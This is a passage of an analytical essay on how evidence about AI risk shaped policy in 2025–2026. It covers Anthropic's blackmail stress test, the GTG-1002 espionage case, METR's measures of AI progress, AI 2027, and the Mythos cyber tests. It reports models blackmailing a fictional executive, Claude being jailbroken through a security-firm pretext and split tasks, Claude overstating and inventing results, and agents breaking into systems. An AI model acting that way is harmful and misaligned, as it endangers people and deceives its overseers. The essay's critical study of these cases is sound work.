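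Coverage of the June study was also uneven. Fortune (2025) wrote that Anthropic had forced the models' behaviour by limiting their choices. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates between 65 and 96 per cent, a range that leaves out the five models with the lowest rates. Anthropic's own wording encouraged the stronger readings. The company wrote that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". This was a confident claim about the models' inner workings, given that Anthropic did not fully trust their stated reasoning.

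In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in a *New York Times* article that opened with the blackmail scenario and called for a federal rule requiring developers to disclose how they test their models. He included the main caveat, that the model had not done this in the real world, and compared the experiment to testing an aeroplane in a wind tunnel. But he was still using the finding to support a policy his company already wanted.

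### Criticism from Britain's AI Security Institute

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues feared that AI safety researchers might make a similar mistake, since many belong to a small, close community that worries about dangerous behaviour and may be too quick to see it.

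They mainly objected that the blackmail experiment shows models can behave harmfully but not how often models would do so in a less contrived situation. They also disliked the description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They pointed out that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how he behaves off stage.

Some of their general criticisms fit this experiment poorly, though they acknowledged that not every criticism applied to every paper. They complained that studies of scheming often rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions, but Anthropic ran each model 100 times, included a control and published its code. They wrote that Anthropic's researchers "admit" in supplementary materials that the scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal, but the researchers also said this in the main article. Their suggestion that models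 may just be following instructions inside a menacing story explains GPT-4.1's behaviour quite well. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed Kyle in 37 per cent of runs even when explicitly told not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, though it might still have been acting out the story.

Anthropic defended the experiment by arguing that a stress test need only show that something can happen. One clear counterexample refutes a developer's claim that safety training prevents blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues anticipated this argument and compared such evidence to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out. A single bad call could be an honest mistake, so one needs to see whether the player keeps doing it. Anthropic's experiment partly meets that standard, because the behaviour recurred across many runs and models, though always in closely related stories.

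Whether the defence succeeds depends on what the finding is used for. A company deciding whether to let an AI agent send email unsupervised should care that blackmail is possible, but a legislator learns almost nothing from the finding about how common blackmail will be. The wind tunnel comparison is also a little generous, because engineers know how conditions in a tunnel relate to flight, while nobody yet knows how a model's behaviour with a fictional inbox relates to its behaviour with a real one.

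Summerfield and colleagues are harder to dismiss than most critics of AI safety research. They worked for a government institute that studies loss of control, and they said they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously.

### What the espionage report claimed

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying operation run largely by AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company called GTG-1002. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

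The attackers got past Claude's safety training by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of its activity. People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, approved the move from scouting to attacking, and decided what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Such measures probably understate the human role, because choosing a target takes little time but shapes the rest of the operation.

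The claim became broader as it was repeated, first by Anthropic itself. In a shorter version on its website, Anthropic wrote that AI had performed 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign", without the word "tactical". The law firm Paul Weiss then told its clients that Claude had executed that share of the operation "independently". The full report said that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work. The shorter version described these errors as occasional. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

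Anthropic released a diagram of the attackers' system, an account of six phases of the attack, and two worked examples. It did not release technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other organisations could look for in their own records. It named no victims, and although it expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese, it did not explain how it had reached that conclusion. These omissions left outsiders with no way to check the most important claims, though secrecy about victims is normal and publishing the basis for an attribution can show spies how to avoid detection.

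Anthropic also went beyond its evidence when it warned that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out large attacks like this one. That may be true, but the group it described was well resourced and professional.

### Reactions in Washington, Beijing and the security industry

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded to the report by demanding tougher regulation and warning on X that AI would destroy people sooner than they expected. A handful of break-ins, in which the AI sometimes made up its results, is weak evidence for that warning. Murphy had wanted regulation for months. In June 2025, Axios (2025) quoted his complaint that companies including Anthropic were racing to release "job-killing" AI. He therefore used the report to support a view he already held, but he was not an ally of the company that published it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported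 that in September 2026 he described AI companies as being in a "blind race to build a death machine first".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. According to The Decoder, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models. LeCun had his own stake, since Meta had given away the parameters of its Llama models and he had long supported openness, although he was reportedly preparing to leave the company. He suggested a motive for exaggeration but did not identify an error in the report. The case also fit his argument poorly because the attackers had used a closed model.

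Security researchers made more useful objections. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, and pointed out that the attackers had relied on well-known tools that existing defences could probably detect. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could make AI models obey so reliably when everyone else struggled to. These are objections to method, and Anthropic could have answered some of them by publishing more data. Anthropic's admission that Claude often exaggerated its successes partly supports Tentler.

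The Republican-led House Homeland Security Committee responded to the report by seeking more information. Its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked Amodei to testify, and in December Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities, appeared at a hearing. Questioning Anthropic before acting on its report was closer to instrumental use than Murphy's reaction was. The report also fit the committee's existing concern about Chinese hacking.

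Chinese officials denied involvement and said their government opposed hacking. Any government would probably say this whether or not it was responsible. Outsiders did not have the evidence behind the attribution, so they could not test the accusation or the denial.

### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun was repeating an accusation the White House had made a month earlier. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), he wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

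David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Amodei also emphasised common ground with Vice President Vance.

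The charge is true only if the rules Anthropic wants would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic, the company wants them for that reason, and it uses alarming findings to get them. Capture has happened only if a government has also adopted such rules and they serve the company.

The claim about costs has decent support. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, argues that only rich companies could afford compulsory independent testing. Developers of open models might be unable to comply with some rules however much they spend, since they cannot recall what they release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) explains that Amodei has used this point against open models. A rule based on it would also remove some of his competitors. Anthropic's findings can help its sales too. The espionage report ends by urging security teams to use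 AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence.

The claim that Anthropic wants regulation mainly to hurt rivals is weaker. Two weeks before Sacks's post, California had adopted SB 53, the state law on frontier models, with Anthropic's support. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it spares most start-ups. Many other state AI bills concerned subjects such as deepfakes and hiring, which had little to do with Anthropic. When critics claimed in August 2026 that Amodei wanted rules that only his company could easily follow, a spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Fortune, 2026). Her denial is weak evidence compared with the details of SB 53, which are public.

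The findings were also poorly suited to discrediting open models, if that was the purpose. In the main blackmail test, Anthropic's newest large model tied for the highest blackmail rate, while two of the three open models had rates below 10 per cent. The espionage report showed that spies had got past the safeguards on Claude, a closed commercial product. However, Anthropic could detect the spies and ban their accounts only because it runs Claude on computers it controls, which is an argument for closed models.

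Even a proven motive would not make either finding false. The chemical industry paid for the rat study on formaldehyde, and the tumours it found were real. Sacks and LeCun had interests too, and this does not make them wrong about Anthropic. Motive matters most when readers have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can run the published blackmail code, so suspicion of Anthropic adds little to what repeating the experiment would show. Only Anthropic and perhaps the authorities it notified have the evidence behind the espionage report, so a sceptic can reasonably give the report less weight. The same sceptic should discount a reassuring report from the company by a similar amount.

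### The break with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Defense Department over how the military could use Claude. The company refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses". In February he and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

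As part of its case, Anthropic argued that leading AI models, the kind of product it makes, were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The department also had doubts about reliability, but it feared refusals more than mistakes. The court record says Claude declined some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted material about violence.

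In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled against one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a law that covers adversaries who might sabotage government systems. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, made under a broader law that does not require bad intentions.

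The appeals court majority relied on Anthropic's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude in ruling against the company, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the definition of a supply chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk. Other developers could conclude from the ruling that it is safer to tell the government less about how they limit their models.

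The dispute counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, since a company trying to win over the government would hardly give up military contracts to keep two restrictions. It does not fully refute the charge, because Anthropic could fight the Pentagon while seeking rules that favor it from Congress or the states, and some customers may trust it more for refusing.

There is little sign that the break changed how officials judged Anthropic's evidence. Sacks had dismissed its warnings as fear-mongering four months before the break, and in July 2026 he was still warning of regulatory capture. The court cases concerned contract terms, restrictions in Claude and the meaning of two laws, and neither ruling depended on whether the blackmail or espionage findings were correct. Anthropic also kept publishing. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*,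 an entry in a catalogue of hacking threats, links to Anthropic's September 2026 report on AI misuse and lists more than thirty of the company's labels for separate groups or cases.

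## Competing evidence about the speed of AI progress, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's blackmail and espionage findings concerned what its models could do in 2025. Governments also wanted to know how quickly later models would improve, because a danger expected in two years calls for different policies from one ten years away. By the summer of 2025, people who expected rapid progress could cite a graph showing a steep rise in the length of tasks that AI models could complete, while skeptics could cite a set of puzzles that the models failed and a trial in which AI slowed programmers down. METR, the nonprofit that later examined Anthropic's research, produced both the graph and the trial.

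### METR's time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success fell as the tasks took people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 per cent. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes, so o3 could be expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

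Forecasts based on the graph depend heavily on the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, which is six and a half doublings beyond o3. Models would reach tasks of that length in nearly four years at seven months per doubling, or in a little over two years at four months per doubling.

In January 2026, METR published a note by one of the measure's main authors on its limits (METR 2026). A time horizon is not how long a model can work alone, and the estimates are imprecise. The best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. An employer also could not hand over every task shorter than the horizon to a model, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per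 cent of the time.

A critic writing in Transformer argued that the graph should not change anyone's view. He thought METR's human testers might have worked faster with different incentives. But if the testers were equally slow on every task, all the horizons would shrink in proportion and the doubling time would stay the same. A more serious problem, which the January note credits Tom Cunningham with raising, is that METR had estimated the length of most of the longer tasks without timing anyone. If those estimates were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

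METR (2025) also wished its blog post had been clearer about which tasks the trend covered. Many readers thought it covered all tasks, but METR was confident only about software tasks that a computer can grade. The paper had discussed this limit at length.

### "AI 2027" reaches the vice president

In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published "AI 2027", a detailed story about an invented company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By March 2027 the systems program better than any person, and by the end of the year they are far more intelligent than people. In one ending they kill nearly everyone, and in the other the United States slows AI development in time and keeps control. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the previous year and publicly criticised its attitude to safety, so he already had a stake in the warning.

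The year in the title of *AI 2027* was an early but plausible date, and by publication Kokotajlo's own median estimate was 2028. This was the first caveat to get lost. Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, was a conversation with Kokotajlo that the *New York Times* ran in May under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The group's later forecasting model was also very sensitive to its assumptions. According to METR's January note, changing the assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last could move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there was little data to guide the choice.

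Six days after the Kokotajlo interview, Douthat released an interview with Vice President J. D. Vance, listed on Metacast as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance, who had told the Paris summit three months earlier that he had not come to discuss AI safety, said he had read "AI 2027" and was worried about such things. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of hand, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Some readers concluded that the scenario had failed to persuade him, since he still thought first about the race with China. Others were encouraged that he had not dismissed a pause outright.

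Vance also told Douthat that the Church was better placed than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. A year later the pope issued an encyclical that urged restraint in developing AI, and Vance called what he had read of it "very profound", according to Political Wire (2026). His praise was consistent with his earlier view and did not commit the government to any action.

### Ursula von der Leyen's budget speech

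In the same month as Vance's interview, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that AI was progressing much faster than expected. She said officials negotiating the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". She did not define human reasoning. The example mainly supported her case for money and flexibility in the budget, so a claim that would alarm some listeners served an argument about growth.

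Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and others wanted to know where the claim came from. After what they described as a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that it had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI. On 10 November 2025, the council published an open letter from 73 scientists asking von der Leyen to retract the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). In the letter, the signatories called the executives' claims marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reproduced in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They feared that von der Leyen was helping to inflate a speculative bubble, according to The National (2025).

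The scientists were right to criticize the sources, because a public body that predicts human-level reasoning within a year should have better evidence than the word of three men whose companies would profit if people believed it. The three also disagreed with each other. In August, Fortune (2025) described a "war of words" between Huang and Amodei about the future of AI. But calling the statements marketing does not show that they were false, and the letter's complaint would have been just as strong if the prediction had come true.

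Shrishak and Birhane (2025) reported a week later that more than 200 scholars had signed. They argued that the same speculation had entered policy, since the Commission's AI Continent plan expected the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, also appears to have cited a study in which AI helped company scientists discover 44 per cent more materials, although the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had disowned it. A spokesperson did not deny that this was her source, according to Science|Business.

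### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published a much more sceptical finding in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In one of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

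Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles grew beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly every time and began to fail at about eight disks, yet it could not solve a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less working, even though they were well below their output limits. Giving them the correct method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers", but acknowledged that their puzzles tested only a narrow range of reasoning.

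The result delighted people who already thought that language models were overrated. Gary Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI's statistics on biological threats for understating the risk, asked whether it was a knockout blow. Others pointed out that Apple had fallen behind in AI and that the paper appeared just before its annual developer conference. Suspicion about Apple's motives is understandable, but several of the same researchers had published similar doubts the year before.

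Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected to Apple's method. Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving some river-crossing puzzles that were impossible, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. He also argued that the models did not have room to write out their answers. A move takes about ten tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so a full solution for a 13-disk tower would not fit within Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens. When he asked for a short program that would solve a 15-disk tower, the models usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. He credited Claude with most of the writing.

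Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but his argument that the models ran out of space was weaker. An early version of his comment miscalculated the limit, and he later accepted that most models failed well before reaching it. He then suggested that the models had cut their answers short. Apple's researchers revised their paper, removing the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that in the eight-disk tower the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, about a sixth of the way through. A model that was only cutting its answer short would leave the list of moves unfinished without breaking the rules.

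So a narrower version of the finding held up, which was that the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when they had to carry out a long, exact procedure without tools. Apple's researchers defended the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam that students sit without software, which is fair if the aim is to study reasoning. But the ban makes the result much less relevant to judging what AI systems could do in the world, where they can write and run programs.

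### The programmers who thought they were faster

In July 2025, METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which found that programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. The 16 programmers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economists and machine learning experts had forecast savings of nearly 40 per cent.

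Screen recordings showed some of the reasons. The programmers spent less time writing code but more time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, and they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still speed up work on new or unfamiliar software, and that later models might speed up these same programmers.

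Many of METR's researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and worried that people were unprepared, so the slowdown was an unwelcome result. They considered presenting the study mainly as evidence that people overestimate AI, which was the stronger finding. They decided that this would give too little weight to the slowdown, partly because the slowdown was in tension with their own time-horizon graph. The tension is smaller than it looks. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a follow-up on 18 real tasks, found that AI agents often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood because of poor tests, formatting or quality. Automatic marking gives credit for such code even though a programmer still has to fix it.

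Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It reported the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original programmers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
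| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR did not trust the new figures. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore missed the work where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thought AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

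People misreported METR's follow-up study in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that claimed METR had now shown an 18 per cent boost in productivity. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", when it had changed from a 19 per cent increase in task time to an 18 per cent decrease. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" may have led to the second mistake, since a hurried reader could take the minus sign to mean a slowdown.

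### Sacks declares the predictions wrong

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it less impressive than its name had suggested. Two days later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that they had predicted a rapid takeoff in which one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the leading models were instead clustering around similar scores, overtaking one another and specialising. Sacks acknowledged strong progress, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his warning that "this could change". The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed Sacks's post in a blog post titled *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

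Sacks was right that close competition among five American companies made it harder to believe that one would soon dominate. But their similar scores do not show how fast the whole group was moving. His timing was also odd, because "AI 2027" did not predict a takeoff until well over a year later. An early end to the argument suited Sacks, who wanted fast growth and light regulation and two months later accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

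His colleague Sriram Krishnan was more definite, calling the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* blamed OpenAI for using a name that people had expected to mark a big advance, and warned that policymakers might now see less need to prepare. It answered Sacks by citing METR's graph, which showed that progress was still rapid. Sacks was comparing companies with each other in one month, while his critics were comparing models over several years.

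### What happened to each claim in 2026

By 2026 the leading models could do most of METR's tasks, so the graph became less reliable just as more people were citing it. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In March METR (2026) disclosed that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. In the same note, it suggested that errors in the estimated length of tasks might also have inflated the leading models' horizons, and that correcting them could cut the figures by about 30 per cent, with a range of 0 to 60 per cent. By August METR's online chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

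METR added much longer tasks in November. Both camps could cite the title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. But METR also tried tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both articles state that the original graph showed a doubling every four months. The main estimate in the 2025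 paper was seven months, so their readers would not learn that the trend had become steeper.

These results are evidence against the view that Apple's puzzles showed progress was about to stop, though they do not test whether a model can now make the 255 moves of the eight-disk tower without a mistake. They also do not settle von der Leyen's prediction. It is unclear whether a model that can do a week of programming but cannot design a useful test is "approaching human reasoning", which is a good reason for officials to avoid such phrases.

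AI progress at first lagged behind the schedule in "AI 2027". In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was running at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo had said in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group published its assessment voluntarily, and critics of AI risk claims used it.

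On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that this was several months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better versions of themselves.) His comparison is rough, because the scenario's multiplier counts only improvements in methods, while METR measured how fast scores rose on an index of tests. Still, the finding weakens the claim that takeoff had been disproved in 2025, because takeoff was supposed to begin with AI speeding up AI research. Sacks could reply that no company had yet pulled far ahead of the others, but similar scores among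 public models would not rule out such a lead, since companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns test scores. As Thomas explains in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, if the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the pace has doubled, but this does not show how much time each team saves or when the next Claude will appear. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but much less sure how much of it was due to AI and how much to other changes at the company. It gave little weight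 to an informal poll in which staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, because its own trial had shown that programmers judge such gains badly.

The technology writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion that month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used data from inside OpenAI and Google on how staff used AI, and found that the work tasks it could handle were much shorter than METR's graph implied. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80 per cent success rate had grown far more slowly between June and October than "AI 2027" or extensions of METR's graph predicted.

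Both could be right. Models may be improving quickly at tasks that a computer can check and slowly at the messier work around them, which would also fit the pattern in METR's November tests. The two estimates also cover different companies, since METR's was for Anthropic alone and Naam used almost no data from Anthropic, which had not published the same kind of detail. The main dispute now is how far improvement on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of research, and it matters a great deal to people who called for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026.

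The people who produced the evidence were the most willing to revise it. METR corrected its graph downwards, abandoned its trial design and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. Apple's researchers withdrew some of their puzzles, Lawsen corrected his arithmetic, and the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026, now had to explain a much higher estimate. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had already expected roughly this result.

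Commentators were more likely to change which measure they cited. In 2025 those who doubted rapid progress cited AI's failures on puzzles, programmers who worked more slowly with it, and the disappointing GPT-5. By late 2026 they cited its poor judgement and workplace data. Those who expected rapid progress moved from METR's graph to Anthropic's index once the graph became hard to read. Neither move is dishonest in itself, since better measures should replace worse ones. Naam's switch is easier to defend than most, because he explained why he now preferred workplace data and praised the forecasters he was criticising. He also asked for more transparency. If Anthropic released figures like OpenAI's, outsiders could check whether its faster progress on tests showed up in its daily work.

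## Claude Mythos, escaped agents and the White House, 2026

Most arguments about the speed of AI progress concerned what models might do in a year or two, so governments could easily put off dealing with them. But in April 2026 Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into another company's systems. By early October President Trump had signed an order on testing, brokered a safety agreement with leading AI companies and set up a task force, though between these steps he also called fears about AI a hoax.

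### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described three flaws that software maintainers had since fixed. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it later prove what it had known. Outsiders could therefore check some of the claims immediately and others later, which was more than Anthropic had offered with its espionage report five months earlier.

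Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

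The announcement also served Anthropic's interests by advertising a product that partners would pay for once their free use ran out, and by making the company look careful. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, which gave it another reason to show that it mattered to national security. But holding the model back meant losing sales, and Anthropic could have gotten plenty of publicity by releasing it.

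### The British test

*That Mythos moment*, an account of the dispute by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that governments wanted independent verification. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and could compare it with the older models it had tested.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the hardest test that Mythos passed, a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network that the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

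The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The researchers had also directed it to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but they could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Journalists took opposite messages from the test. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented it as a warning. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, led with the doubt about well-defended systems and wrote that the model struggled with complex attacks, although it had just done better at one than any previous model. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the institute had backed up Anthropic's claims about finding flaws. That is only partly right, because the institute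 used its own practice targets and did not check the thousands of flaws in real software. More usefully, Willison (2026) also passed on the observation that results improved as the testers spent more on computing. If that continues, defenders may have to outspend attackers.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the stronger version was the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April, and some early tests had used a weaker one. Shah (2026) therefore seems to have misunderstood the May results when writing, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities in a month. The 3 in 10 result widely quoted in April probably understated the capabilities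 of the model that banks and technology companies were already using.

### How much of it was hype

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and that no disaster had followed its release. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that the argument had mixed up: finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

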